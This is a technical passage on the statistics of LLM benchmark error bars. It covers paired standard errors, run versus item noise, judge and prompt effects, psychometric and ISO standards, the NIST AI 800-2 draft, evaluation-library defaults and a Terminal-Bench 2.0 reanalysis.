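Computing a paired standard error for every pair of models on a leaderboard is tedious, and it isn't obvious how to print the results beside the list. Wang published a possible solution in December 2025 and has since revised it. He collected millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, then calculated the paired standard error for every pair of models on each benchmark. For MATH-500, for example, the data include about 1,000 answers per model to each question.

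The paired standard error turned out to be predictable. For two models with similar scores, it is usually close to the item-level standard error of either one:

- SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N)

This is the table's row for a correlation of 0.5. Wang explains it by assuming that the chance of success on each item follows a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so most items are either very easy or very hard. Half of a single model's variance comes from differences between items and half from luck in answering. If both models have the same chance on each item, the half from item differences cancels when their scores are subtracted. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two halves from luck, p(1 − p), which is also the variance of one model on its own.

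A reader can estimate the paired standard error from published totals. For two models scoring near 50% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it is about 2.2 points, so their scores must differ by about 4.4 points for the difference to be significant. The unpaired formula would require a difference of 6.2 points.

Wang's other main finding is that run noise is usually larger than item noise in paired comparisons, at least at temperatures of about 0.7 to 1. On MATH-500, the item part of the paired standard error was typically less than half of the run part. For a single model's score, item noise is often larger, as on the LeetCode problems. Pairing removes most of the item noise but leaves the run noise, so reruns are much more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score.

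His HumanEval example, which assumes 164 problems and scores near 50%, shows how well the two methods work together. All figures are in percentage points.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

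Averaging alone leaves the item noise, and pairing alone leaves the run noise. Using both leaves only the noise from items on which the models' true chances of answering correctly differ. The last column isn't comparable with Miller's detectable differences, because a true difference of the size it lists would reach significance only half the time. For 80% power, the 2–4 points become about 3–6.

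To measure the remaining item noise, an evaluator has to subtract the run noise from the raw spread of the differences, as with a single model. In a test with five answers per question on MATH-500, skipping this correction left an error of about 70% in the estimated variances, and adding questions didn't reduce it.

The rule of thumb has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests where the models are close to guessing, their results are almost independent, so the paired standard error is larger than the rule predicts. Lower temperatures can make item noise the larger part of the total noise. All the data come from benchmarks that grade answers as right or wrong, and Wang didn't correct for clusters.

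Averaging over many runs also changes what the comparison measures. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and model B has 61%. Enough runs will show that B is better, but the difference hardly matters, and a majority vote over many answers would give both models 100%. In another of Wang's examples, A has a 10% chance on every question, while B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. B's average is far higher, but if a program can check the answers, A will eventually solve every question through repeated attempts, while B will stay at 50%.

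To compare two models on several benchmarks, Wang suggests dividing each difference by its paired standard error to get a z-score, then adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of their number. Miller's invented models also have scores on HumanEval and MGSM, and Dreadnought is ahead on both. Galleon's z-scores are about 3.6 on MATH, −1.5 on HumanEval and −1.6 on MGSM, which combine to 0.3. Galleon's lead on MATH is the only significant difference, and with equal weights there is no evidence that either model is better overall.

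### Training curves

Developers often compare two training methods by testing the models at regular intervals during training and plotting the scores. If one curve stays above the other throughout, the result looks convincing because it seems to have been repeated at every checkpoint.

Every checkpoint on the two training curves answers the same items, so if those items happen to suit one method, its curve will be higher every time. The variation along the curves reflects run noise and small changes during training. It doesn't show how the gap would change with new items. In theory, even two perfectly smooth, separate curves could swap order on a new edition of the benchmark.

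This is harmless when the paired item noise is small, which is likely if both models started from the same checkpoint. Wang gives an example from SWE-bench Verified in which one curve was above the other throughout:

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | No meaningful difference |
| Paired, one answer per task | z-score of 1.7 |
| Paired, averaged over five consecutive checkpoints | z-score of 3.5 |

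The item part of the standard error was about a sixth of the run part. With that ratio, averaging over five checkpoints should raise a z-score of 1.7 to about 3.6, very close to the actual result. Wang's online table has similar figures for closely related models. On SWE-bench Verified, the paired standard error is 1.9 points with one answer per task, and the item part is 0.22. A one-point gap that persists after averaging is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of tasks.

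Models from different developers can differ much more in which items they solve, so comparing their curves requires a paired test. Showing that one training method is better also requires training runs with new seeds, since each curve comes from a single run.

### Prompts that favor one model

Pairing works for configurations too. If a prompt lowers both models' scores by 5 points, the shift cancels in the difference. A prompt that lowers only one of them does not cancel, and this is a model-by-prompt interaction. To measure it, an evaluator can run both models with the same C prompts and work with the C differences. Here is an invented example:

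| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 66 | 73 | 68 | 71 | 69.6 | 2.7 |
| Model B | 67 | 64 | 69 | 66 | 67 | 66.6 | 1.8 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The standard error of the mean difference is 1.0/√5 = 0.45 points. With the multiplier of 2.78 for five configurations, the 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 4.2 points. Treating the two rows of scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.46 and an interval that includes zero. As with a single model, this interval applies to new prompts on the same items. A claim about new items also needs the paired item-level standard error.

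In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, more specific prompts raised the average of 15 models by 0.028 on one text-similarity measure. An equal gain for every model would not affect comparisons, but some models moved by as many as ten places in the ranking, so the gains were not equal. The changes in rank exaggerate the changes in score, because the models in the middle were so close together that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one past several others. The strongest and weakest groups stayed the same.

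*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a judge grade four models' answers using five paraphrases of the same prompt. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. On MT-Bench the ranking never changed. Rank changes alone don't show how large the interaction between model and prompt is, since nearly equal models can swap places after a tiny change in score. The size of each score difference and its standard error are more informative.

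### Judges that favor one model

Anand's September 2026 study gives a formula for comparing two systems (a system being a model with a particular prompt) when the same judges score both on the same items. A hard item or a strict judge affects both systems and cancels. Four variances remain:

- variance of the difference = 2 × [V_item/N + V_judge/C + V_both/(NC) + V_run/(NCK)]

V_item comes from systems doing unusually well or badly on particular items, and V_judge from judges preferring particular systems. V_both comes from judges' preferences that appear only on certain items, and V_run from differences between repeated judgments of the same answer. C is the number of judges. The factor of 2 is there because both systems contribute variance.

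N does not appear under V_judge, so more items cannot remove a judge's preference for one model's style.

Anand estimated the variances from nine judges' ratings of 42 systems on a scale of 0 to 5. With 30 items, one judge and one run, the difference needed for significance was 0.58 points on AlpacaEval 2, 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.71 on Arena-Hard. It was 1.24 on a fourth set, which Anand built from items that separate systems strongly. Even with unlimited items, the difference needed would be between 0.40 and 1.09 points. Like Wang's thresholds, these differences are 1.96 standard errors, so they don't guarantee 80% power.

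The next table uses the variances that Anand's results imply for MT-Bench. Each cell is the smallest significant difference between two models' scores, in points on the rating scale.

| Items | 1 judge | 2 judges | 5 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Adding a second judge to 30 items helps as much as adding 970 items with one judge. An evaluator who bootstraps only the items would not notice that the resulting intervals are too narrow. In Anand's data, they were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

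Anand then collected 60 published improvements on judge-scored benchmarks and converted them to the same scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points. All 17 of the improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than the 0.54 points needed with its 80 questions and one judge.

This is a serious warning, but it doesn't prove that the 17 improvements were noise. The outdated and deliberately weak judges on Anand's panel increased the disagreement. The formula also treats the two systems as random picks from a varied set of 42. Many papers compare two versions of one model. A judge's preference for their style is likely to be similar for both versions, so more of it should cancel out.

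Asking judges to choose between two answers, instead of rating each separately, made them agree much more about which systems were better. It also introduced a bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing every pair in both orders cancels the average effect of position.

Even then, with one judge and 500 items, two systems' win rates had to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant. Anand's variances imply that this threshold would still be about 9 points with unlimited items, so nearly all of it came from the judge's preferences. The judges agreed so well on the overall ranking largely because the systems were far apart, with win rates from 10% to 87%. For two systems a few points apart, adding a second judge still helps more than adding several hundred items, and lowers the threshold from 10 points to 7.5.

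## What testing standards and official guidance ask for

Exam writers had to choose between error bars long before anyone benchmarked a language model. In the United States, their main rulebook is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional bodies publish together: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The current edition, which NCME's web page *Testing Standards* still presents, dates from 2014. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee that is revising it.

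### Reliability as agreement between replications

Chapter 2 of the Standards defines reliability as the consistency of scores across replications of a testing procedure. The handbook chapter *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) uses the same definition and distinguishes reliability from reliability coefficients, which are only one way to measure it.

The definition is incomplete until someone decides what counts as a replication. Standard 2.1 therefore requires test developers to state the range of replications clearly, "along with a rationale for the choice". Some conditions, such as the time limit, stay fixed across replications, while others, such as the questions, the day of the test and the marker, can vary. These correspond to the fixed and random factors in the first section.

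Several of the other standards would change how developers report benchmark scores:

- **2.3:** Every subscore that people will interpret needs its own measure of precision. A benchmark with 23 category scores would need 23 error bars.
- **2.4:** If the interpretation rests on a difference between two scores, the difference needs its own standard error.
- **2.6:** A standard error for one kind of variation is not interchangeable with a standard error for another kind.
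- **2.7:** If scoring involves judgment, test developers need evidence that markers agree and, separately, that test-takers perform consistently. Markers can agree perfectly about an essay by a pupil who would have done badly on a different topic.
- **2.10:** If the procedure allows major variations, such as a large-print edition, each one needs its own analysis. Two harnesses for the same benchmark are a similar case.

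Standard 2.6 rules out presenting a run-level standard error as if it covered new items. The comment on Standard 2.19 also calls it unacceptable to write only that "the reliability/precision of scores on test X is .90". A proper report would explain which two sets of scores the developers compared, how far apart the sittings were and who took the test.

The Standards give the test developer some freedom to choose between items and configurations. They say that most testing programs expect scores to hold across alternate forms of the test (new items), occasions, testing contexts and markers. They also describe a standard error that includes more of the relevant sources of error as preferable, but acknowledge that no study can cover them all. For a benchmark, this supports using the combined standard error.

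Exam boards give every candidate the same instructions and time limit, and require every marker to follow the same rules, so little variation between configurations is left to estimate. Public benchmarks lack this advantage because nobody can impose one prompt and harness on everyone who runs them.

### The standard error of measurement

The usual error bar for an individual's exam result is the standard error of measurement (SEM). Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average over unlimited replications. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability is the true-score share of that total, so the error share is 1 − reliability, and:

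- standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose pupils' exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.91. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is 10 × √0.09 = 3 points, so a pupil who scores 70 has a 95% interval of roughly 64 to 76. Standard 2.13 requires test developers to report the SEM in the same units as the score.

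The standard error of a group's mean, unlike the SEM, measures how much the average would vary with another group of pupils. If 400 of these pupils take the exam, it is 10/√400 = 0.5 points, which is far too small to use as an error bar for one pupil. The Standards also warn against the opposite mistake of using the SEM to judge the precision of a school's average.

Standard 2.17 concerns group averages. Even if a school tests every pupil it has, the Standards advise treating those pupils as a sample, because conclusions about a school usually extend to future pupils. The same reasoning applies to benchmark items, so running a model on every item in a benchmark doesn't make the item-level standard error zero.

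### Lord's formula

A model taking a benchmark is like one pupil taking an exam, so its score should have a standard error of measurement (SEM). The item-level standard error is the same thing, even though it is the standard error of a mean, because the mean is over questions, not pupils.

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, derived an SEM for individual test-takers in the 1950s. He assumed that the questions are a random draw from a large pool. A test-taker who could answer a share θ of the pool then gets a number right that follows a binomial distribution, with variance Nθ(1 − θ). Lord's estimate for someone with X right answers out of N is:

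- standard error of measurement = √(X(N − X)/(N − 1)) questions

Dividing Lord's formula by N expresses the standard error as a share of the questions, √(p(1 − p)/(N − 1)). This equals the item-level standard error √(s²/N) for right-or-wrong items. The shortcut √(p(1 − p)/N) differs only in using N instead of N − 1. For a model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Lord's formula gives 8.95 tasks, or 1.79 percentage points, and the shortcut also gives 1.79 points.

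Lord's formula, which needs only one test-taker, is consistent with the classical formula, which needs a group. Across a group, the average of Lord's squared standard errors equals the variance of the scores times 1 − r, where r is a reliability coefficient called KR-21.

The more common coefficients, Cronbach's alpha and KR-20, usually give a smaller SEM. They leave out the overall difficulty of the questions, because a hard set lowers everyone's score without changing who did better. The Standards likewise distinguish relative interpretations, such as a place in a ranking, from absolute ones, such as whether a candidate has reached the required level.

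The same distinction applies to paired comparisons of models and single scores. If two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across items, half of each model's item-level variance comes from shared difficulty. The SEM that corresponds to alpha is then 1.79 × √0.5 = 1.27 points. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.27 = 1.79 points, which matches Wang's rule of thumb in the previous section.

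Lord's assumption that items are drawn at random makes the standard error too large for most exams, because exam boards keep the mix of topics and difficulty similar in every form. Qiu's intervals on MATH-500 were too wide for the same reason.

### Scores near a threshold

When an exam has a pass mark, errors in scores near that mark can change who passes. AI developers face the same problem when they set a score as the threshold for extra safeguards. Standard 2.14 therefore requires an SEM near the pass mark, and Standard 2.16 requires an estimate of how many test-takers would get the same decision if tested twice.

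Suppose the threshold is 50% on a 500-item benchmark and a model's true accuracy is 52%. The item-level standard error is 2.2 points, so the model would cross the threshold on about 81% of sets of items, and two independent sets would lead to the same decision only about 70% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would have nearly the same standard error but would cross the threshold almost every time.

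### Why coefficients from people don't carry over

Some benchmarks are exams written for people, and these often come with a published reliability coefficient. That coefficient may not apply to AI models, because it describes a test together with a group of test-takers. The Standards warn that it falls when the group's abilities are more alike.

The exam with an SEM of 3 points shows how large the effect can be. Assume that the SEM stays the same for every group:

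| Group taking the exam | Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 9.5 points | 0.91 |
| AI models from several years, weak to strong | 20 points | 0.98 |
| Leading AI models at one time | 2 points | 0.31 |

A developer could raise the coefficient from 0.31 to nearly 1 by adding a few obsolete models, without making the exam any better at separating the leading ones.

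The spread of scores is also hard to estimate from a handful of models. Exam boards calculate it from thousands of pupils, while a standard deviation from five scores is very rough. The models are not a random sample from any obvious population, and several may be versions of the same model.

The SEM carries over better than the coefficient, but it also depends on the score. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for the reliability of a benchmark at each level of ability:

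- reliability at a given ability = 1 − 1/(I × σ²)

σ² is the variance of the models' abilities, which are measured in log-odds. I, the test information at a given ability, is the sum of P(1 − P) over the items, where P is the chance that a model of that ability answers the item correctly. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√I. The table applies these formulas to 100 equally difficult items, with σ = 1.

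| True score | Standard error of the score (points) | Standard error of ability (log-odds) | Reliability at that ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.01 | about 0 |

The error bar on the score is shortest at 99%, where the benchmark is least able to tell models apart, because a large difference in ability near the top of the scale becomes a tiny difference in score. A single coefficient for all the models would hide this, and so would a column of short error bars.

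### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement scientists describe the same problem in terms of repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement under changed conditions. The main sources for these terms are ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, and the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a reference dictionary.

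| Term | Conditions | Closest match for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same method, laboratory, operator and equipment, within a short time | Several runs in one session with the settings unchanged |
| Intermediate precision | Same method and laboratory, over a longer time, possibly with a new operator or calibration | Runs weeks apart, perhaps after a change to the provider's servers |
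| Reproducibility | Different laboratories, operators and equipment | Other teams using their own harnesses, judges or prompts |

ISO 5725 splits the variance of a single result in much the same way as the section on configurations did:

- reproducibility variance = variance between laboratories + repeatability variance

For one run of a benchmark with N items, the repeatability variance is W/N and the variance between laboratories is S + I/N, where I is the interaction variance. Their sum, S + (I + W)/N, is the variance of a score from one randomly chosen configuration.

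The standard also gives a rule for comparing two results, which should differ by less than 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 × √2) in 95% of cases. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, W is 0.05, and configurations shift the score by a standard deviation of 3 points. Ignoring the interaction, the repeatability standard deviation is 0.7 points and the reproducibility standard deviation is 3.1. Two runs by one team should therefore agree within about 2 points, but the scores of two teams using their own configurations could be 8 points apart.

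These terms don't fit AI benchmarks exactly. In an ISO 5725 experiment, all the laboratories follow the same written method, so changing the prompt might count as using a different method. The *Vocabulary* allows measurement procedures to differ, as long as the report specifies what changed. AI researchers often use "reproducibility" to mean getting the same score again with the same code and settings, which is closer to what metrologists call repeatability.

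Neither repeatability nor reproducibility obviously covers the variation that comes from using new items. Laboratories in a reproducibility experiment all measure samples of the same material, and their instruments are not made up of sampled questions. An evaluator could therefore show excellent repeatability and reproducibility on a benchmark of 30 items and still not know how the model would do on another 30. Educational testing has methods for dealing with this uncertainty, including generalizability theory.

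### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper. One question in the 2025 version is whether the paper reports error bars that are "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about statistical significance. The guidelines for answering "yes" include the following:

- State which factors of variability the error bars capture.
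- Explain the method of calculation, such as a formula or a bootstrap, and its assumptions.
- Make clear whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.
- Avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

The first guideline matters most here because an author who followed it would not print an unexplained "±". Following the last one would reveal the Wald intervals that extend above 100%.

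The checklist lets the author choose the factors. Its examples are the train/test split, model initialization, the random drawing of some parameter, and an overall run under given conditions. These suit researchers who train and test a new model. Someone who evaluates a finished model through a provider's service can't vary the initialization, and the examples don't include prompt wording or the judge. An author could satisfy the guideline by reporting only run-to-run variation and labeling it correctly, even if the paper's main claim is about general ability.

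The checklist mainly requires disclosure, since authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the conference does not automatically reject a paper for that answer.

### NIST AI 800-2

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the closest thing to official American guidance on benchmark scores. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until March 31. The guidance was probably still a draft in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) linked to the initial version.

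The third part of the draft NIST AI 800-2, on analysis and reporting, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, describes the details. Practice 3.1 identifies the randomness in a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items as additive sources of variation. Practice 3.2, on sharing data, suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as totals. Practice 3.3 calls for evaluators to qualify their claims.

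"Additive" is correct for the underlying variances, but the ordinary item-level standard error already contains both and needs no extra run-level term.

The draft acknowledges that the analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format or the conditions of the task environment, although changes in these can shift scores randomly or systematically. It also discusses sensitivity analyses, in which evaluators vary the settings to see how the results change. The draft therefore includes variation across items and runs in the error bar, but mostly leaves variation across configurations to separate tests and caveats. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

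This division is defensible because few evaluators can describe a population of harnesses to sample from. But it relies heavily on claims keeping their qualifications. "The model scored 80% ± 3.5 points with this prompt and harness" is a sound statement, but people who repeat the score elsewhere will probably leave out "with this prompt and harness".

### Objections to the draft

The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal alongside accuracy. They use the word in the engineering sense. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, following ISO/IEC TS 5723, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required without failure. A test can therefore be reliable in the psychometric sense while the agent it measures is unreliable.

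Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They measured consistency under the same conditions and robustness to changed ones, which are close to repeatability and reproducibility. They also measured how well agents predicted their own failures and how harmful those failures were. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The models are now old, and the researchers call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

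The main dispute with the draft is about repeated runs. NIST lists the number of trials per item as a setting to choose by weighing cost against uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers, who used five runs per task, think repeated runs should be a basic requirement. In an invented example with 100 tasks, agent A always solves the same 70 and always fails the other 30, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task.

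| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 70% | 70% |
| Item-level standard error, one run | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Item-level standard error, five runs | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Run-level standard error, one run | 0 | 4.6 points |
| Tasks solved in all five runs, on average | 70 | 17 |

One run can't distinguish the two agents, but five runs can. The difference matters to anyone who deploys them, because a company could keep agent A away from the 30 tasks it fails but couldn't do the same with agent B. However, the five runs don't make agent A's average more precise. NIST's framing suits an evaluator who wants the average score, and the Princeton framing suits one who wants to know whether the agent will succeed every time.

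The researchers also recommend testing systematic variations of prompts, data formats and technical conditions, and reporting how performance changes. This addresses configurations more fully than the draft does. It still doesn't give a configuration-level standard error, because deliberately awkward rewordings help find weaknesses but don't represent users' requests as a random sample would.

Another of their findings supports checking the items first. Some tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, had grading errors, so an agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, the scores for predicting failure improved for almost every agent.

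### Guidance for third-party evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance in July 2026 for outside organizations that run existing benchmarks. The guidance builds on the NIST draft. It recommends using power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough items, and balancing the number of items and trials against the budget. Interpreting results is outside its scope, so it does not cover which error bar supports which claim.

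The guidance is firmer about configurations, but its recommendations concern evaluation design rather than statistics. It asks evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and the same judges for every model they compare. It also asks them to validate automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, because even a shared judge can score one model's style more favorably.

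Evaluators may use different prompts and other generation settings for different models if they want to measure each model's best performance. They can then adjust the prompt over successive runs, provided they document every change and its effect. Because they don't choose the final prompt at random from reasonable prompts, the spread of scores across these runs is not a standard error for the final score. If they tuned the prompt on the same items used for the final score, part of the improvement may also be luck. Testing the model on new items would show how much of the improvement remains.

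## What published evaluations report

Evaluators usually report the standard error their software calculates, so the default settings of a few open-source libraries determine what many published error bars measure.

### Software defaults

LM Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), from Biderman and colleagues, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), are libraries for running benchmarks on language models. Both report an item-level standard error by default, but they handle repeated answers differently.

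lm-eval computes the standard error of a plain average as s/√N, where N is the number of items. For other scores, such as F1, it resamples the items, according to LM Evaluation Harness' *Metrics*. LM Evaluation Harness' *Entry Points* gives the default number of resamples as 100,000. Setting that number to zero turns off all standard errors, even those for plain averages, which don't need resampling.

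When a model answers each item several times, lm-eval reduces the answers to one score per item before it calculates anything else. By default, it keeps the first answer and ignores the rest, according to LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics*. An evaluator could therefore generate 64 answers per item and get the same score and standard error as from one. In the code, exact match, a common metric for written answers, instead defaults to pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Evaluators who want the average over all the runs should request it explicitly.

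Inspect averages the scores of each item's answers and then applies s/√N to the N averages, as UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains. This is the correct item-level calculation. But users can switch off the averaging, and Inspect then calculates the standard error as if every answer were a separate item.

The table applies these settings to the invented ten-item table from the first section, with its four runs.

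| Setting | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| lm-eval, first answer only | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| Inspect, average of the four answers | 0.60 | 0.135 |
| Inspect, averaging switched off | 0.60 | 0.078 |

By default, neither library groups related items, so the error bar on the reading test DROP would be about a third as long as Miller's clustered formula gives. Inspect can calculate the clustered version if the user labels each item's cluster. The functions in lm-eval receive only a list of scores, so its users have to do the clustering themselves. Inspect's documentation gives the example of clustering a science benchmark by question category, which suits a claim about science in general but not one about those particular categories.

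Inspect also offers 95% intervals, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong items. It has two limitations:

- It uses p(1 − p) even after averaging several runs, so extra runs don't shorten it. In Miller's example with 100 items and ten runs, it would imply a standard error of about 5.0 points, while the correct one is 3.2.
- For clustered items, it estimates the effective sample size from the results. This is impossible when the score is exactly 0% or 100%, so the software goes back to using the full number of items. Anglin's method avoids this by taking the correlation within clusters from earlier results.

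The documentation suggests checking whether the intervals for two models' accuracies overlap. For models tested on the same items, a paired comparison is much better.

Neither lm-eval nor Inspect calculates a configuration-level standard error by default. With lm-eval, users can run several prompts for one task and compare the scores. Inspect can collect ratings from several judges and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well the judges agree, not the standard error of the benchmark score.

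In 2024, Biderman and colleagues charted the GPQA scores of several OpenAI and Anthropic models twice, once with a single run per model and once with 95% intervals from ten runs. The two charts led to very different conclusions about which models were better. Biderman and colleagues also pointed out that the default error bars in their own tool, lm-eval, instead estimate how much scores would vary with new questions from the same source. A reader who saw the second chart and then used lm-eval could easily assume that the two kinds of error bar were the same.

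### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical tests. The share with error bars could be higher, since a paper can include a standard error without including a test.

Other surveys are smaller but more specific. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 tests of language models' values and found reliability statistics in only three. Scores on their own benchmark moved by more than 20% of the scale when they changed conditions such as the role a model played or the topic of the question, although the models stayed in roughly the same order. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out the variance due to prompts or temperature. The original papers on SWE-bench and τ-bench give no intervals.

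When developers do print error bars, they often fail to label them. Arawjo gives several examples:

- Scale AI, a data company, prints a mean with an unexplained "±", and its full leaderboard calls the figure only a "range".
- Epoch AI's interactive charts identify their bars as standard errors in just two of the views.
- METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, labels its bars as 95% intervals. It was the only organization he found that used them.

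### Error bars that hold the items fixed

Several well-known evaluations of advanced models report only run-to-run noise. The table lists them based on Messing's descriptions and adds two benchmarks that sample items, for comparison.

| Evaluation | Source of the error bar | Items | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | Resampled attempts at each problem | Fixed | A rerun on the same problems would agree |
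| MLE-bench and PaperBench | Variation between repeated runs | Fixed | A rerun on the same tasks would agree |
| Vals.ai, an evaluation company | Variation between repeated runs | Fixed | A rerun on the same tasks would agree |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Spread of attempts within each task | Fixed | A rerun on the same tasks would agree |
| AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena | Sampling of items | Random | New items of the same kind would agree |

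A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, says that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The intervals leave out differences between problems, so they are too tight for a claim about problems in general.

The error bars can also be too narrow for a claim about the same problems. As with the bootstrap over items, resampling makes the variance too small, here multiplying it by (K − 1)/K for K attempts per problem. On the invented ten-item table, the run-level standard error would be 0.043 instead of 0.050. With two attempts per problem, the error bar would be 29% too short, and with one attempt its length would be zero. Multiplying the resampled standard error by √(K/(K − 1)) corrects this if there are at least two attempts per problem.

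Anthropic has labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that readers can't tell from this label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what confidence level. The most natural reading is that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars don't follow the advice in Miller's paper, which Anthropic promoted, to treat questions as a sample from a larger population. They would be correct for the narrower claim that a rerun on the same problems would give a similar score.

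### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 reanalysis

Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how much the choice of error bar can affect a leaderboard. The benchmark has 89 command-line tasks, and agents attempt each one at least five times. Messing analyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six harnesses. He ranked the models by their scores with one harness, Terminus 2, which gave 16 pairs of neighboring models. He then compared three 95% intervals:

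- the leaderboard's own interval, which reflects only reruns of the same 89 tasks
- an interval that treats the tasks as a sample, with a paired calculation for the gap between two models
- a wider interval that also allows for some harnesses suiting some models better than others

The leaderboard's intervals separate four of the 16 neighboring pairs. The widest intervals separate none.

A second analysis suggests that the choice of tasks is enough to produce most of this result. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings* covered 26 entries from the public leaderboard, each a combination of a model and a harness. It resampled whole tasks but did not account for how scores might vary with other harnesses. Even so, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighboring entries were too close to separate. The entries ranked fifth to thirteenth all scored between 62% and 67%.

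The same analysis found significant differences in 77% of all 325 possible pairs of agents. Neighbors are harder to separate because a ranking puts agents with similar scores next to each other. Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores can be used to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but usually not to tell which of two similar agents is better.

The analysis also found an intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between attempts at the same task, so most of the variance usually came from differences between tasks. This range is enough to estimate the standard errors for a model that scores 50% with five attempts per task. The last row adds Messing's estimate of 3.5 points for the standard deviation of the model-by-harness interaction.

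| What changes in a repetition | Standard error of the score (points) |
|---|---|
| Only the model's random choices | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| The tasks too | 4.1 to 4.9 |
| The tasks and the harness | 5.4 to 6.0 |

Even with unlimited attempts, the standard error for new tasks would still be 3.7 to 4.7 points.

The harness term also limits how much adding tasks can help. If each model's interaction with the harness has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the gap between two models has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points from this source alone. With one harness, two models' scores would have to differ by almost 10 points for the difference to be significant, even with unlimited tasks and attempts. Running both models with all six harnesses would reduce the required difference to about 4 points.

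### Are harnesses interchangeable?

These figures depend on treating harnesses as a random factor. Messing counts a harness as a kind of prompt because it sets the instructions, the tools and the loop in which the agent works. His method assumes that the six harnesses are interchangeable examples from a larger set and all measure the same skill.

Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* lists Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI among the harnesses, alongside independent ones such as Goose. Developers presumably design their harnesses for their own models. A poor result for a Claude model in Codex reflects a real weakness of that combination, but few customers would choose it. Counting that result as random variation makes the error bar wider than most users need.

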